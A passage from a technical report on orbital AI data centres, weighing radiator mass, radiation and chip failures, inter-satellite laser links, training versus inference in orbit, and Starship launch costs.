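The difference could decide whether Starmind stays within the four tonnes its licence allows. At Forethought's 3.6 kilograms per square metre, its 230 square metres of radiator would weigh about 830 kilograms. The solar array would weigh about 1,700 kilograms if SpaceX builds it like the newest Starlink's, and Nvidia's computer weighs 500. That leaves about a tonne for the structure, thrusters, lasers and everything else. At 10 kilograms per square metre, the radiator would weigh 2,300 kilograms, and these three parts alone would exceed the limit.

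Punctures are the main reason to accept extra weight in a radiator. A radiator is large, thin and filled with liquid, so a grain of debris can drain it. Turyshev treats hits as random events, so the chance of completing a mission without one is e raised to the power of minus the expected number of hits. If an average of one puncture is expected in five years, a radiator with a single coolant loop has a 37% chance of still working at the end. If engineers split it into ten independent loops, each has a 90% chance, and the satellite will most likely lose one loop or none. Splitting it adds valves, sensors and pipes. AI1's design includes backup pump loops and shielding against small debris.

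The best evidence for light radiators comes from ground tests. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center built and tested carbon composite panels that shed about seven times as much heat per kilogram as conventional metal fins. Forethought estimates that this works out to roughly 90 watts per kilogram for a whole system, which is seven times the Station's figure but half of Forethought's own cautious figure. Nobody has flown such panels at the size an orbital data centre needs.

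Musk has answered doubts by pointing to SpaceX's more than 10,000 Starlink satellites, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft*. They show that the company can cool large quantities of electronics in orbit cheaply. But the newest Starlink's solar array produces only about 50 kilowatts, less than a third of what AI1 will draw on average. Until the first AI1 satellites fly, the case for cheap cooling is based on laboratory tests and calculations.

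### Solar cells, chips and radiator in one panel

Engineers could also eliminate the pumps and the separate radiator. The integrated-panel study proposes a panel 6.4 millimetres thick, with solar cells on the sunny side, a radiator on the shaded side and the chips in between. Each panel is 1.7 metres square and supplies its own chips with a kilowatt.

A vapour chamber behind the chips, a sealed cavity two millimetres deep, holds a little water at low pressure. The water boils where the chips heat it, and the vapour spreads through the cavity and condenses on the cooler parts. A mesh then wicks the liquid back to the chips. This can move heat about a metre without a pump, far enough to warm the whole back of the panel almost evenly.

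Because the heat starts out spread over the entire solar array, the radiator does not need to be hot. The back face sheds only about 460 watts per square metre, so it can run at 35 °C, with the chips about six degrees warmer. The drawback is that the radiator is as large as the solar array, while a separate two-sided radiator at 45 °C would be only 41% as large.

Cool chips also run faster and use less energy, because they leak less current and can run at a lower voltage. The study estimates a clock speed of 2.6 gigahertz for a cool chip, against 2.05 for the same kind of chip with coolant at 60 °C. The hot chip would also use a third more energy for each token, the fragment of a word that a language model produces at each step. The gains over ordinary liquid cooling at 45 °C are much smaller, about 9% in speed and 4% in energy. The study extrapolates all these numbers from one published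 operating point of Nvidia's Rubin, and nobody has measured them. They do suggest that running a radiator hot to save mass reduces the work the chips can do.

The integrated panel is still only a design, and both its chips and its solar cells would have to be custom-made. The study estimates about 112 kilowatts of compute per tonne of satellite, compared with the 70 SpaceX gives for AI1. Most of that advantage comes from the solar cells, which would turn 27% of the light into electricity and produce about 363 watts per square metre. At SpaceX's figure of 250 watts per square metre, the same panel would provide about 77 kilowatts per tonne.

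## Radiation, broken chips and the lack of repair

A satellite with enough power and cooling still has to keep its chips working for about five years, and no technician can replace the ones that break. The evidence so far suggests that ordinary breakdowns, which also happen on the ground, will cost an orbital data centre more than radiation will, although most discussion is about radiation.

### Slow damage and sudden errors

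Fast particles, many of them protons trapped by the Earth's magnetic field, constantly pass through a satellite in low orbit. They leave electric charge in the insulating layers of its chips. The charge builds up over years until transistors leak current and switch at the wrong voltage, and eventually the chip fails. Engineers measure the accumulated radiation dose in rads. One rad is a hundredth of a joule absorbed per kilogram, and a krad is a thousand rads.

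A single particle can also flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. This doesn't permanently damage the chip, and rewriting the bit corrects the error, but until then the computer has a wrong value. Occasionally a particle causes a latch-up, a short circuit that can destroy the chip.

The dose depends mainly on altitude and shielding. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google expect 150 rads a year behind 10 millimetres of aluminium, or 750 over five years. Turyshev puts the five-year dose at about 5,000 rads behind only a few millimetres of shielding, in a dawn-dusk orbit at 600 km. Trapped protons become about ten times as common with every 300 km of altitude, according to Forethought. If Google's estimate holds at 650 km, where its satellites would fly, the dose behind the same shield would be about 500 rads a year at 800 km and 2,200 at 1,000 km. At 1,000 km, the top of Starmind's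 licensed range, satellites would receive as much radiation in four months as Google's would in five years.

Thicker shielding is cheap but heavy. Forethought estimates that launching a 20-millimetre shielding shell would cost $200,000 at $500 per kilogram, compared with about $9 million for the chips inside. These figures imply that the shell would weigh 400 kilograms, a tenth of what a Starmind satellite may weigh.

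Shielding does much less to prevent bit flips, because it stops the slower particles but lets the most energetic ones through. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), which describes a fault-tolerant AI chip for satellites, gives a rate in low orbit of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ flips per bit per day. At that rate, the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100 would have about 320 flips a day. Error-correcting memory corrects nearly all of them. It stores about one extra bit for every eight bits of data, and uses the extra bits to correct any single wrong bit in a word and to detect two.

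Some manufacturers sell chips hardened against radiation, but van Berkel (2026) rules them out in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* because they are expensive, slower, and several generations behind. Companies therefore plan to fly ordinary data-centre chips and correct the errors. Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy can recover from glitches caused by charged particles, according to Mediasat's *Nvidia unveils supercomputer for orbital data centers* (2026).

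### Google's beam test

Google tested its Trillium TPU and the server that hosts it at the Crocker Nuclear Laboratory in Davis, California. A cyclotron fired 67-million-electronvolt protons in a beam eight centimetres wide, enough to cover both the processor and its memory. The main heatsink, which the chip needed to run at full power, would have blocked the beam, so the engineers aimed from below, through the chassis, a smaller heatsink and the circuit board. Under the beam, the chip ran memory tests, arithmetic tests that hardly used the memory, and a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models.

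The memory tests first showed irregularities at 2 krad, 2.7 times the expected five-year dose. The engineers took one chip to 15 krad, 20 times the expected dose, and all the other tests still ran correctly. No chip suffered a permanent failure from accumulated dose.

The engineers also counted errors. The expected number of errors per year in orbit is the yearly dose of 150 rads divided by the average dose between errors.

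| Error | Average dose between errors | Errors per year in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong result with no warning | 17 rads | 9 per chip |
| Memory error detected but not corrected | 44 rads | 3.4 per chip |
| Crash of the AI chip | 5,000 rads | 0.03 per chip |
| Crash of the host's processor | 450 rads | 0.3 per host |
| Crash of the host's memory | 400 rads | 0.4 per host |

These results suggest that accumulated dose is a minor problem at 650 km behind good shielding, but they are weaker evidence about rare failures. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of chips fail at a given dose, Google would have to test about 300 chips and see no failures. The chip that reached 15 krad received a century's worth of orbital radiation without a destructive latch-up, which is still compatible with a rate of up to 3% per chip per year. The beam also contained only protons, while cosmic rays include heavier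 nuclei that deposit far more charge and are more likely to cause a latch-up. The result may not apply to Nvidia's Rubin either. Chips became less sensitive to radiation for many generations, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that this trend stops beyond the 5-nanometre generation.

The few other tests had broadly similar results. Forethought reports that NASA exposed Nvidia graphics chips to 6 krad without a permanent failure, and *Space AI* (2025) describes a Jetson board that kept working under radiation but performed worse. The consulting firm BCG is much more pessimistic, saying that unprotected electronics can fail within 30 to 50 days. But behind just a few millimetres of aluminium, a chip at 600 km would receive only about 140 rads in 50 days, a fifteenth of the dose that first disturbed Trillium's memory, so BCG's figure could only apply to electronics with almost no metal around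 them.

### Errors in service

If Rubin chips behave like Trillium, the 72 chips on a Starmind satellite will produce nearly two silent errors a day. These errors hardly matter for inference. If each chip handles one request per second, they would corrupt about one answer in three million, and a chip can reload the model from a clean copy at any time.

Forethought's estimate of 0.01 to 0.1 uncorrectable memory errors per chip per year looks too low, because Forethought also cites Google's measurement as one error per 10 million inferences, or about three a year at one inference a second. Nishball and colleagues assume that radiation puts chips in orbit out of action 5% of the time, which is too high. Even if every uncorrectable memory error stopped all 72 chips on a satellite for ten minutes, the satellite would lose only about 0.5% of its time.

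Training is more exposed, because thousands of chips build on each other's results. A training run regularly saves its state, called a checkpoint, and returns to the last one after an error. Leaving out the time to restart, Turyshev's formula for the share of time lost is

c/τ + R·τ/2

where c is the time a checkpoint takes, τ is the interval between checkpoints and R is the number of errors per hour. The loss is smallest when τ = √(2c/R). If a checkpoint takes one minute, uncorrectable memory errors alone would cost a run on one 72-chip satellite about 3% of its time, and a run on 1,000 chips about 11%.

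Silent errors are harder to handle because nothing triggers a return to an earlier checkpoint. A run on 10,000 chips would have a silent error about every six minutes. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends several layers of defence, including repeating critical calculations and checking whether outputs are plausible. Google's engineers think the error rate is probably acceptable for inference, but that its effect on training needs more study.

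### Solar storms

A solar storm can greatly raise the error rate for a few hours or days. *Safe-NEureka* cites up to one bit flip per hundred bits per day during extreme events in geostationary orbit, some 36,000 km up, which is about two million times the normal rate there. The Earth's magnetic field protects low orbits better, but this protection is weakest near the poles, where dawn-dusk orbits pass. X-rays from the Sun arrive after eight minutes and protons after about an hour, so an operator would have a little time to shut the chips down.

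A cloud of plasma follows at least 18 hours later. It heats the upper atmosphere, which swells and drags on satellites. In February 2022 a moderate storm brought down 38 of 49 newly launched Starlink satellites, which were still at 210 km, while satellites at 550 km coped. Forethought expects a storm as severe as the one in 1859 every 150 to 500 years, a chance of 1 to 3% in any five-year period. Nobody knows how well a large constellation would survive it. Spare satellites would offer little protection, since the storm would hit them too.

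### Ordinary failures

Chips also break on the ground. Forethought cites a cluster of 16,384 H100s at Meta that had 419 hardware failures in 54 days, about one every three hours. Technicians replaced the broken parts and the training run continued. Forethought derives a failure rate of 9% a year from this record. Counting all 419 failures would give 17% a year, so the 9% must leave out about half of them, apparently those outside the processors and their memory.

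Failed chips in orbit are not repaired or replaced. If 9% fail each year, 91% still work after one year, 83% after two and 62% (0.91⁵) after five. A satellite launched with 100 kilowatts of chips would have 62 kilowatts still working after five years, even though the operator paid to build and launch solar panels, radiators and structure for 100. On the ground, the operator also buys replacement chips, but can plug them into the existing power and cooling. Forethought therefore adds 38% to its cost estimate for everything except the chips.

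That is probably too much, because 38% is the loss at the end of the five years. On average over the period, 80% of the chips are working, so each unit of computing needs about 25% more panels, radiators and launch. Turyshev's formula for satellites that fail at random gives nearly the same answer, 27% for a loss rate of 10% a year. The table repeats this calculation for the range of published failure rates.

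| Chips lost per year | Working after five years | Working on average | Extra panels, radiators and launch | Spare chips needed to end at full capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 93% | 8% | 16% |
| 6% | 73% | 86% | 16% | 36% |
| 9% | 62% | 80% | 25% | 60% |

The lower rates come from Nishball and colleagues, who estimate that 3 to 6% of the chips in a cluster on Earth have a failure each year that needs a person to fix it. Their estimate is a better guide to orbit than Meta's count of hardware failures, because a remote restart may have fixed some of the failures Meta counted. They assume 20% spares in orbit, compared with up to 5% on the ground. By the table's arithmetic, 20% spares make up for losses of about 3.6% a year, which is near the bottom of their range.

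Engineers could avoid part of the waste by sizing the solar panels for the chips expected to survive. Forethought assumes 50% more panels at launch because silicon cells degrade, but if only 62% of the chips still work after five years, the degraded panels can power them without the extra 50%. Forethought mentions this saving but has not modelled it.

Other failures, such as a dead pump, a thruster fault or a collision with debris, would disable a whole satellite. BCG calculates that, after five to ten years of progress on launch prices and weight, computing in orbit would cost 1.8 times as much as on the ground if 30% of satellites failed, and 1.5 times if 10% did.

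### Are five-year chips worth repairing?

Defenders of disposable satellites argue that the chips will be out of date in about five years anyway. This is a good reason not to build a satellite that lasts 15 years, but early failures still matter, because a chip that fails after six months loses nine tenths of its useful life.

Turyshev's formula shows that obsolescence only slightly reduces the percentage that chip failures add to the cost of useful computing. Suppose that the value of a chip's output falls by 20% a year as better chips appear, and that 10% of the chips fail each year. Over five years, obsolescence alone multiplies the cost by 1.58, and obsolescence and failures together multiply it by 1.93. Failures therefore add 22%, compared with 27% if the chips never became obsolete.

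Operators can also run the hardware hard before launch so that weak parts fail on the ground. Nishball and colleagues budget about $10,500 for this burn-in on two servers that cost $880,400. It should help because new electronics fail more often in their first weeks, and some of Meta's failures may have been such early failures. But burn-in doesn't reduce the steady rate of later failures, and launch vibration can damage solder and connectors afterwards. Even with burn-in, Nishball and colleagues assume 20% spares.

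### Repair by robot

BCG rates in-orbit maintenance at 4 to 5 on NASA's nine-point scale of technical readiness, where 9 means proven in operation, and expects it to take more than ten years to reach 9. Few companies will invest in repair robots until there are many satellites to repair. Nishball and colleagues are more optimistic. In their cost model, better robots double the life of an orbital data centre from five years to ten, starting in 2032.

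*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* describes what a robotic repair service would involve. Its one-megawatt design has ten satellites and a spare, with the chips in 200 cartridges of 25 kilograms each. It assumes that 24 cartridges, or 12%, fail every year. Each cartridge would hold two or three of today's chips, so the failure rate per chip is nearer 5%. Besides replacing failed cartridges, robots would swap every cartridge for a newer one every four years and service storage, pumps and batteries. They would do about 400 jobs a year for each megawatt, and a gigawatt would need 64 to 80 robots working around the clock.

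The satellite has to cut power to a five-kilowatt cartridge before the robot disconnects anything, because without coolant the cartridge warms by about 0.4 degrees a second and uses up a 25-degree safety margin in about a minute. The robot must then wait for the power electronics to discharge, because they can store enough energy to damage its gripper.

Replacing only the cartridges keeps the panels and radiators in use. Universe Today's *Robots, Not Astronauts, Will Have to Fix Space Data Centers* points out that discarding a whole satellite throws away tonnes of working equipment along with its old chips. In the repair study, replacing whole satellites every four years requires launching 12.5 tonnes a year per megawatt, while replacing only the cartridges requires 1.25 tonnes.

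That tenfold saving does not hold for Starmind. The study assumes satellites that weigh 50 kilograms per kilowatt, and its repairable data centre needs 5.3 to 9 tonnes launched a year per megawatt, including all other spare parts, replacement satellites and packaging. A Starmind satellite at its four-tonne limit weighs only 23 kilograms per kilowatt. Replacing the whole fleet every five years would take 4.6 tonnes a year per megawatt, or about 5.7 with a quarter added to make up for dead chips. If SpaceX can build satellites that light, throwing them away may take no more launches than repairing them.

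## Links between satellites, and which AI work they allow

Chips in orbit have to exchange data with other satellites and with the ground. Inference needs little of this exchange, but training one large model needs so much that today's links between satellites are far too slow for it.

### Why training needs constant exchange

Engineers usually train a large model by giving each group of chips a complete copy of it and a different slice of text. Each group runs its text through the model, measures how wrong the predictions were, and computes a gradient, which lists how much each parameter should change. Each group's gradient is different, so the groups have to average their gradients before changing any parameters, or the copies would no longer match. This averaging, called an all-reduce, happens at every training step.

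Kees van Berkel, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, considers a model with a trillion parameters. He allows 12 bytes per parameter for the gradient and related numbers, so each training step involves 12 terabytes, or 96 trillion bits. The table gives the time to send that amount once.

| Connection | Speed | Time to send 12 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest commercial satellite lasers | 1 gigabit/s | 27 hours |
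| Starlink laser | 100 gigabits/s | 16 minutes |
| Google's laboratory link | 800 gigabits/s | 2 minutes |
| Google's proposed link | 10 terabits/s | 10 seconds |
| One rack in a ground data centre, all 72 cables | 58 terabits/s | 1.7 seconds |

Gradients take two to four bytes per parameter, so a system that sent only gradients would be three to six times faster in every row.

Inference has no averaging step, and its output is small. Nishball and colleagues estimate that a B300 chip running DeepSeek's R1 model produces about 5,100 tokens a second. At about four bytes per token, 72 such chips would send roughly 12 megabits a second, which an ordinary home internet connection could carry.

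### Google's close formation

A laser beam spreads as it travels, so the power reaching the receiver falls with the square of the distance. After 5,000 km, the beam from a 10-centimetre telescope covers a spot at least 95 metres in radius, and a receiver of the same size as the telescope collects at most 1.6 millionths of a watt. Transceivers used in fibre networks on the ground are much faster than satellite lasers, but they need to receive a few hundred millionths of a watt.

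Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google therefore propose flying the satellites close enough together for fibre-network equipment to work. Their design has three steps.

1. Send 24 slightly different infrared wavelengths through one telescope. Each carries 400 gigabits a second, for a total of 9.6 terabits. Enough light arrives for this at distances up to about 300 km.
2. Replace the single telescope with several smaller ones. At 1.25 km, four beams fit into the same 10-centimetre opening without blurring into each other, and at 320 metres 16 fit. Sixteen beams with all 24 wavelengths would carry about 150 terabits a second.
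3. Hold the satellites 100 to 200 metres apart, in the formation of 81 described earlier.

The third step depends mostly on choosing the right orbits. The satellites return to almost the same relative positions after each lap, but the Earth's equatorial bulge slowly distorts the formation. In Google's simulation, changing the formation's proportions from 2:1 to 2:1.0037 reduces the correction needed to less than 3 metres per second a year for each kilometre from the centre. Google also proposes a machine-learning flight controller to keep the satellites from colliding. The lasers must point to within about a millionth of a radian, or 5 millimetres at 5 km, which commercial satellite terminals already do.

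Larger formations would be harder to hold. At the same spacing, 8,000 satellites would fill a circle of about 10 km radius, and those at the edge would need velocity corrections of up to 30 metres per second a year. SpaceX's satellites are also much bigger than Google's. Each is 75 metres across, so two whose centres were 100 metres apart would have a gap of only 25 metres.

None of this has been tested in space. On a laboratory bench, Google's engineers sent 800 gigabits a second in each direction, about a tenth of the proposed rate, across a short gap. The prototype launched in October 2026 is a single satellite, so it can't test the links. The two satellites planned for 2027 will test them, but they won't show whether dozens of satellites can hold formation, each with up to eight close neighbours.

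### A gigawatt training run in orbit

Van Berkel makes the most detailed argument against training in orbit. He compares a gigawatt data centre of 8,000 racks with 8,000 satellites that carry about one rack each. The satellites fly either in a flat grid, where each has lasers to four neighbours, or in a cube of 20 by 20 by 20, where each has lasers to six. All the lasers run at Starlink's 100 gigabits a second. He calculates how much data can pass from one half of the network to the other.

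| Network | Capacity between halves | Time for 12 terabytes to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Ground data centre | 28,800 terabytes/s | 0.4 milliseconds |
| Satellites in a cube | 10 terabytes/s | 1.2 seconds |
| Satellites in a flat grid | 2.25 terabytes/s | 5.3 seconds |

By his figures, the chips finish the arithmetic for one step in about 3 milliseconds, so in orbit they would spend more than 99% of their time waiting for data. He roughly estimates that training would cost over 100 times as much as on the ground. He does not find it credible that training frontier models in orbit will be cost-effective within two to three years, and thinks even ten years looks optimistic.

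His model overestimates how well a ground cluster would perform, however. It splits a million tokens among 8,000 racks, so each rack gets 125 tokens, about a paragraph. Each rack would then need 1.7 seconds to receive the averaged gradients through its own cables, so a ground cluster run this way would also spend nearly all its time waiting. Real training runs use 40 to 70% of their chips' capacity because engineers spread each copy of the model over many racks and give each copy much more text per step. Satellites could work the same way.

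A fairer comparison is the total capacity of each machine's links. A ground rack has 7.2 terabytes a second and a satellite in the cube has 0.075, about 100 times less, so van Berkel's conclusion holds with today's lasers. But six lasers of 10 terabits a second each would give the satellite 7.5 terabytes a second, slightly more than the rack. He considers such lasers and still expects the orbital network to be worse, partly because data would have to pass through many satellites. Those hops would add about 600 microseconds, which hardly matters for training steps that last a second or more.

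Training in orbit therefore depends mainly on whether 10-terabit links work across thousands of moving satellites. In van Berkel's designs, 32,000 to 48,000 beams would have to stay on target, and the network would have to route around every satellite that failed.

### Can one satellite hold a frontier model?

One Starmind satellite could probably hold a model of about a trillion parameters in memory. Such a model takes up one or two terabytes, at one or two bytes per parameter. If each of the satellite's 72 chips had only as much memory as the much older H100, the satellite would have 5.8 terabytes. The leading companies don't publish the size of their best models, and one with ten trillion parameters would need 10 to 20 terabytes.

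The satellite also needs memory for the requests it is working on. A language model stores intermediate results for every token it has read in a KV cache. *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (Troch, Sanchez-Vital and colleagues, 2026) uses a figure of 12.6 gigabytes for a 32,000-token prompt to Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion parameters. At that size, the 3.8 terabytes left after loading a two-terabyte model would hold the caches for about 300 such prompts. Van Berkel estimates that running eight copies of a trillion-parameter model with fast responses takes a handful of racks. He expects more efficient chips to let a single satellite do this work, and he considers inference in orbit promising if they do.

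Smaller satellites are more limited. Bargatin and colleagues connect the nodes of their tethered design with optical fibres along the tether, and assume that each node holds a model of about 10 gigabytes. A trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would be 100 times larger. They too chose inference because they consider the links needed for training impractical in orbit.

Data centres on the ground often divide inference between machines to use the chips more efficiently, and Troch and colleagues calculate which divisions would work between satellites. One machine can read the prompt and send its KV cache to another, which writes the answer. This transfer happens once per request and accounts for 24 to 31% of the user's wait for the first token over a 100-gigabit link, but only 4 to 6% over an 800-gigabit link. A distance of 1,000 km adds only about 3 milliseconds, but keeping a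 link at 800 gigabits over that distance may be unrealistic.

Engineers can also split the model itself, with one machine computing which earlier tokens matter and another doing most of the remaining arithmetic. The two machines have to exchange data at every layer for every token. Qwen3-235B has 94 layers, so if the machines were on satellites 100 km apart, light would spend 63 milliseconds travelling back and forth for each token, which would limit the answer to 16 tokens a second. Troch and colleagues find that satellites have to be within one to three kilometres of each other to write 100 tokens a second, and within a few hundred metres for 1,000. Satellites in a formation like Google's would be close enough.

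### The link to the ground

According to Nishball and colleagues, a satellite in low orbit is over a given ground station for only five to seven minutes per pass. The rest of the time, its traffic has to go through other satellites. They estimate that this can add 30 to 80 milliseconds each way, for example when a satellite over the Indian Ocean serves a customer in the United States.

Troch and colleagues calculate how long a signal takes to travel to a cluster in a dawn-dusk orbit and back, excluding other delays. Through relay satellites, the round trip takes about 5 milliseconds for a user directly beneath the orbit and 80 milliseconds for a user on the equator at noon. If the noon user's request instead travelled by fibre to a ground station near the orbit's path and went up from there, the round trip would take about 150 milliseconds. Through a relay in geostationary orbit, it would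 take about 520 milliseconds for any user.

Few people would notice an 80-millisecond delay in a chat. An AI agent that uses tools on Earth would face that delay each time it waits for a result. A thousand tool calls in a row would add 80 seconds, which is tolerable in a task that takes hours. Robots that need an answer within a few milliseconds would have to get it from a nearby computer.

Clouds block lasers, so an operator that sends data directly to the ground by laser needs stations in many places to be sure some have clear skies. Starmind's satellites will instead pass their results to Starlink, which reaches its users by radio. Radio gets through clouds but carries less data. Bargatin and colleagues estimate that a Starlink satellite can send about 20 gigabits a second to the ground, or 100 terabits a second for a constellation of 5,000.

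One estimate is that inference will need about 10 gigabits a second per megawatt, including images, audio and video, or 10 terabits a second per gigawatt. Text alone would need far less. Starlink has roughly doubled in size since that estimate, but even 200 terabits a second would serve only about 20 gigawatts if Starlink had no other customers. The full Starmind constellation of 175 gigawatts would need nearly nine times that capacity.

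Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the ground link the critical bottleneck in *Toward Communication-Efficient Space Data Centers*. They note that links to satellites carry tens to hundreds of gigabits a second, while the network inside a large data centre carries petabits a second, thousands of times more. But most of a data centre's traffic stays inside it, and could also stay inside one in orbit. Ten trillion tokens of training text take up about 40 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second link could send up in about nine hours. The ground link is a more serious limit for video and for customers who want to process large archives.

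### Training that communicates rarely

In DiLoCo, a training method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups average their results. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, also compresses the data and sends it in portions while training continues. In tests on models with billions of parameters, it cut the required bandwidth about a hundredfold with similar quality.

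A hundredfold cut in communication would help as much as replacing Starlink's 100-gigabit lasers with Google's proposed 10-terabit ones. The average exchange time per step would fall from 16 minutes to 10 seconds. Van Berkel writes that there are "no obvious alternatives to all-reduce". The copies do still have to be averaged at some point, but he doesn't consider averaging them less often.

Copies of a model that are trained separately drift apart between exchanges, and the loss of quality tends to grow with the number of copies. If each satellite trained its own copy, a gigawatt of satellites would have thousands of them. Published tests have used far fewer copies, and models much smaller than a trillion parameters. It would be more practical for each formation to train one copy together. A formation of 81 Starmind satellites would draw about 14 megawatts, so a gigawatt would consist of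 about 70 formations. These could exchange updates over slow links, but the satellites within each formation would still need terabit links.

The method also reduces the need to move into orbit, because a company that can train over slow links can spread a training run across several ordinary sites on the ground, wherever power is available.

Some training work already resembles inference. In reinforcement learning, copies of a model attempt many tasks, and a central cluster adjusts the parameters according to how well they did. Satellites could run these attempts independently and send back only text. They would need the updated model regularly, and a two-terabyte model takes 27 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second link, so this approach would suit long tasks better than short ones.

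### Which work could move first

Processing data that satellites have already collected gains the most from being done in orbit. Thummala and Falco at Cornell University propose ruling out computing locations that fail a hard requirement, then scoring the rest on delay, reliability, cost and other measures. In one example, a system that watches a spacecraft's data for signs of a hacker must respond within 250 milliseconds. With their illustrative figures, only the spacecraft's own computer, at 90 milliseconds, and an orbital data centre, at 180, are fast enough. A cloud data centre takes 320 milliseconds and a computer at the ground station 600. They also note that onboard processing is most useful when it greatly shrinks the data, because the raw data is expensive to send down.

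This is a small market, as the forest-fire example showed. The first large market is likely to be inference with models that fit on a single satellite, especially when nobody is waiting for each reply, such as summarising documents overnight or long tasks by AI agents whose tools can run beside the model. This work needs no formation flying and no lasers faster than today's. Wall reports that Nvidia is promoting Kyber Galaxy for inference by AI agents and for analysing satellite data, the two uses that today's links can support.

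## Launch prices and the full cost of computing in orbit

Single satellites could run inference with today's links, so whether companies move it to orbit depends mainly on cost. Nishball and colleagues compare two small data centres built in 2026, each with 16 of Nvidia's B300 chips and a power draw of 30.5 kilowatts. The one in orbit costs $4.1 million, compared with $1.4 million for the one on the ground, although the computers cost about $1 million in both. The largest extra cost is the launch, at $1.6 million.

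Estimates of today's launch price differ nearly sixfold. The consulting firm Bain & Company gives about $600 per kilogram for Falcon 9, SpaceX's main rocket. Nishball and colleagues give $1,400 to $1,800, and the public price that Turyshev uses works out to about $3,400. A Falcon 9 lifts about 23 tonnes, so a flight would cost $14 million at Bain's figure and $78 million at Turyshev's. Bain's figure probably reflects SpaceX's own cost, and Turyshev's the price a customer pays for a whole rocket. SpaceX can launch its own satellites at cost, but a company like Starcloud has to pay the customer price.

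### How reuse lowers the cost

Starship has two stages. The booster, Super Heavy, does the first part of the climb and flies back to the launch site, where two mechanical arms on the tower catch it. The upper stage, called the Ship, carries the cargo to orbit and then has to survive the fall back through the atmosphere. Forethought assumes that SpaceX can build a booster for $60 million and a Ship for $30 million. The cost per kilogram is then

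(B/n + S/m + R) / M

where B and S are the building costs of the booster and the Ship, n and m are the number of flights each makes, R is the cost of operations and refurbishment per flight, and M is the payload in kilograms.

| Flights per booster | Flights per Ship | Building cost per flight | Operations and refurbishment | Payload | Cost per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $90 million | $5 million | 200 tonnes | $475 |
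| 10 | 1 | $36 million | $5 million | 180 tonnes | $228 |
| 10 | 10 | $9 million | $5 million | 150 tonnes | $93 |
| 25 | 25 | $3.6 million | $4 million | 150 tonnes | $51 |
| 50 | 50 | $1.8 million | $3 million | 150 tonnes | $32 |
| 100 | 100 | $0.9 million | $2 million | 150 tonnes | $19 |

The payload shrinks with reuse because a stage that comes back needs landing fuel and equipment, which take the place of cargo.

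Reusing the booster alone halves the cost, but SpaceX would still throw away a $30 million Ship on every flight, which accounts for $167 of the remaining $228. Getting to $100 therefore depends on reusing the Ship. Once each vehicle flies about 20 times, the work between flights costs more than building the vehicle. Forethought assumes that this work gets cheaper with practice. If it stayed at $5 million, 25 flights per vehicle would bring the cost down to $57 instead of $51, and 100 flights would bring it to $39 instead of $19.

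SpaceX has to pay for fuel and ground work on every Starship flight, however often the rocket flies. Forethought estimates that the 4,500 tonnes of liquid oxygen and methane cost $900,000 and the ground work $1.1 million, for a total of $2 million per flight, or $13 per kilogram. A later version of Starship that carries 200 tonnes could lower this minimum to $10 per kilogram.

Ten flights would be a modest total for a booster, since SpaceX has reused one Falcon booster 33 times and about 15 reuses is typical. Falcon's upper stage is never recovered, so Falcon's record is little help in predicting how often a Ship, Starship's upper stage, can fly. The Ship's underside gets hotter than 1,400 °C during re-entry, and Musk has called a reusable heat shield the biggest remaining problem for Starship.

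### Starship after fifteen flights

SpaceX caught a Ship, Starship's upper stage, for the first time on 14 November 2026, at the end of Starship's fifteenth test flight. According to The Vanguard USA's *SpaceX Catches Starship Upper Stage From Orbit on Flight 15* (2026), the Ship had circled the Earth 14 times and released 26 of the new Starlink V3 satellites. Starship had first reached a stable orbit only on 28 September, according to The Insider's *SpaceX впервые вернула Starship с орбиты на стартовую башню* (2026).

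SpaceX has not yet flown any Ship twice. Musk inspected the Ship that came back and found its heat shield and engines in generally good condition, according to Soha's *Viral khoảnh khắc tỷ phú Elon Musk hóa 'Iron Man đời thực'* (2026). He thinks it could fly again within weeks, but says SpaceX still has many problems to solve before a Ship can take off again almost at once, like an airliner. The next flight, on 16 December at the earliest, will use a new Ship and a new booster, according to TuttoTech's *Starship Flight 16 potrebbe arrivare il 16 dicembre* (2026). SpaceX will therefore almost certainly not refly a Ship before 2027.

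The booster has a longer record. SpaceX has caught three and flown two of them again, one with 24 of its original 33 engines, according to Spaceflight Now's *Starship • Flight 11*. All three were an older version. In November, SpaceX tried to catch a booster of the current version, but a low-fuel alarm ended the engine burn that should have sent it back to the tower, so it turned away and blew itself up over the Gulf of Mexico (IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery*).

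Starship is still an expensive way to reach orbit. If a Starlink V3 satellite weighs about two tonnes, as a commenter on Forethought's report estimates, the November flight carried 52 tonnes. At Forethought's estimated costs for a rocket that flies once, that comes to about $1,800 per kilogram, no cheaper than Falcon 9. SpaceX had no need to fill a test flight, but the cost per kilogram depends heavily on how full the rocket is. Even with ten flights per vehicle, a 52-tonne cargo would cost about $270 per kilogram, compared with $93 for a full load.

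### The rivals

In May 2026 Forethought judged that the closest competitors were three to five years behind. Blue Origin, which has applied to fly 51,600 satellites, landed the booster of its New Glenn rocket in November 2025. But New Glenn carries only 45 tonnes, and the company has shelved work on a reusable upper stage. It has announced a larger version that would carry more than 70 tonnes, perhaps in 2027. Soon afterwards Blue Origin lost its only launch pad, and people in the industry expected this to set it back a year, according to a June 2026 comment on Forethought's report.

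China's Long March 9 would match Starship's payload of 150 tonnes, but Forethought does not expect it to fly before 2030. Europe, Japan and India have no comparable programme. A reader pointed out to Forethought that two smaller American companies may do better than their size suggests. Stoke Space is developing a fully reusable rocket called Nova. Rocket Lab's Neutron will discard its upper stage, but that stage should be cheap to build.

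Without a rival, SpaceX has little reason to pass its savings on to customers. Forethought's figures are costs to SpaceX, and a customer might pay several times as much. According to Nishball and colleagues, SpaceX envisions about $250 per kilogram for Starship, above the level at which Forethought finds orbital computing competitive.

### What the cost models find

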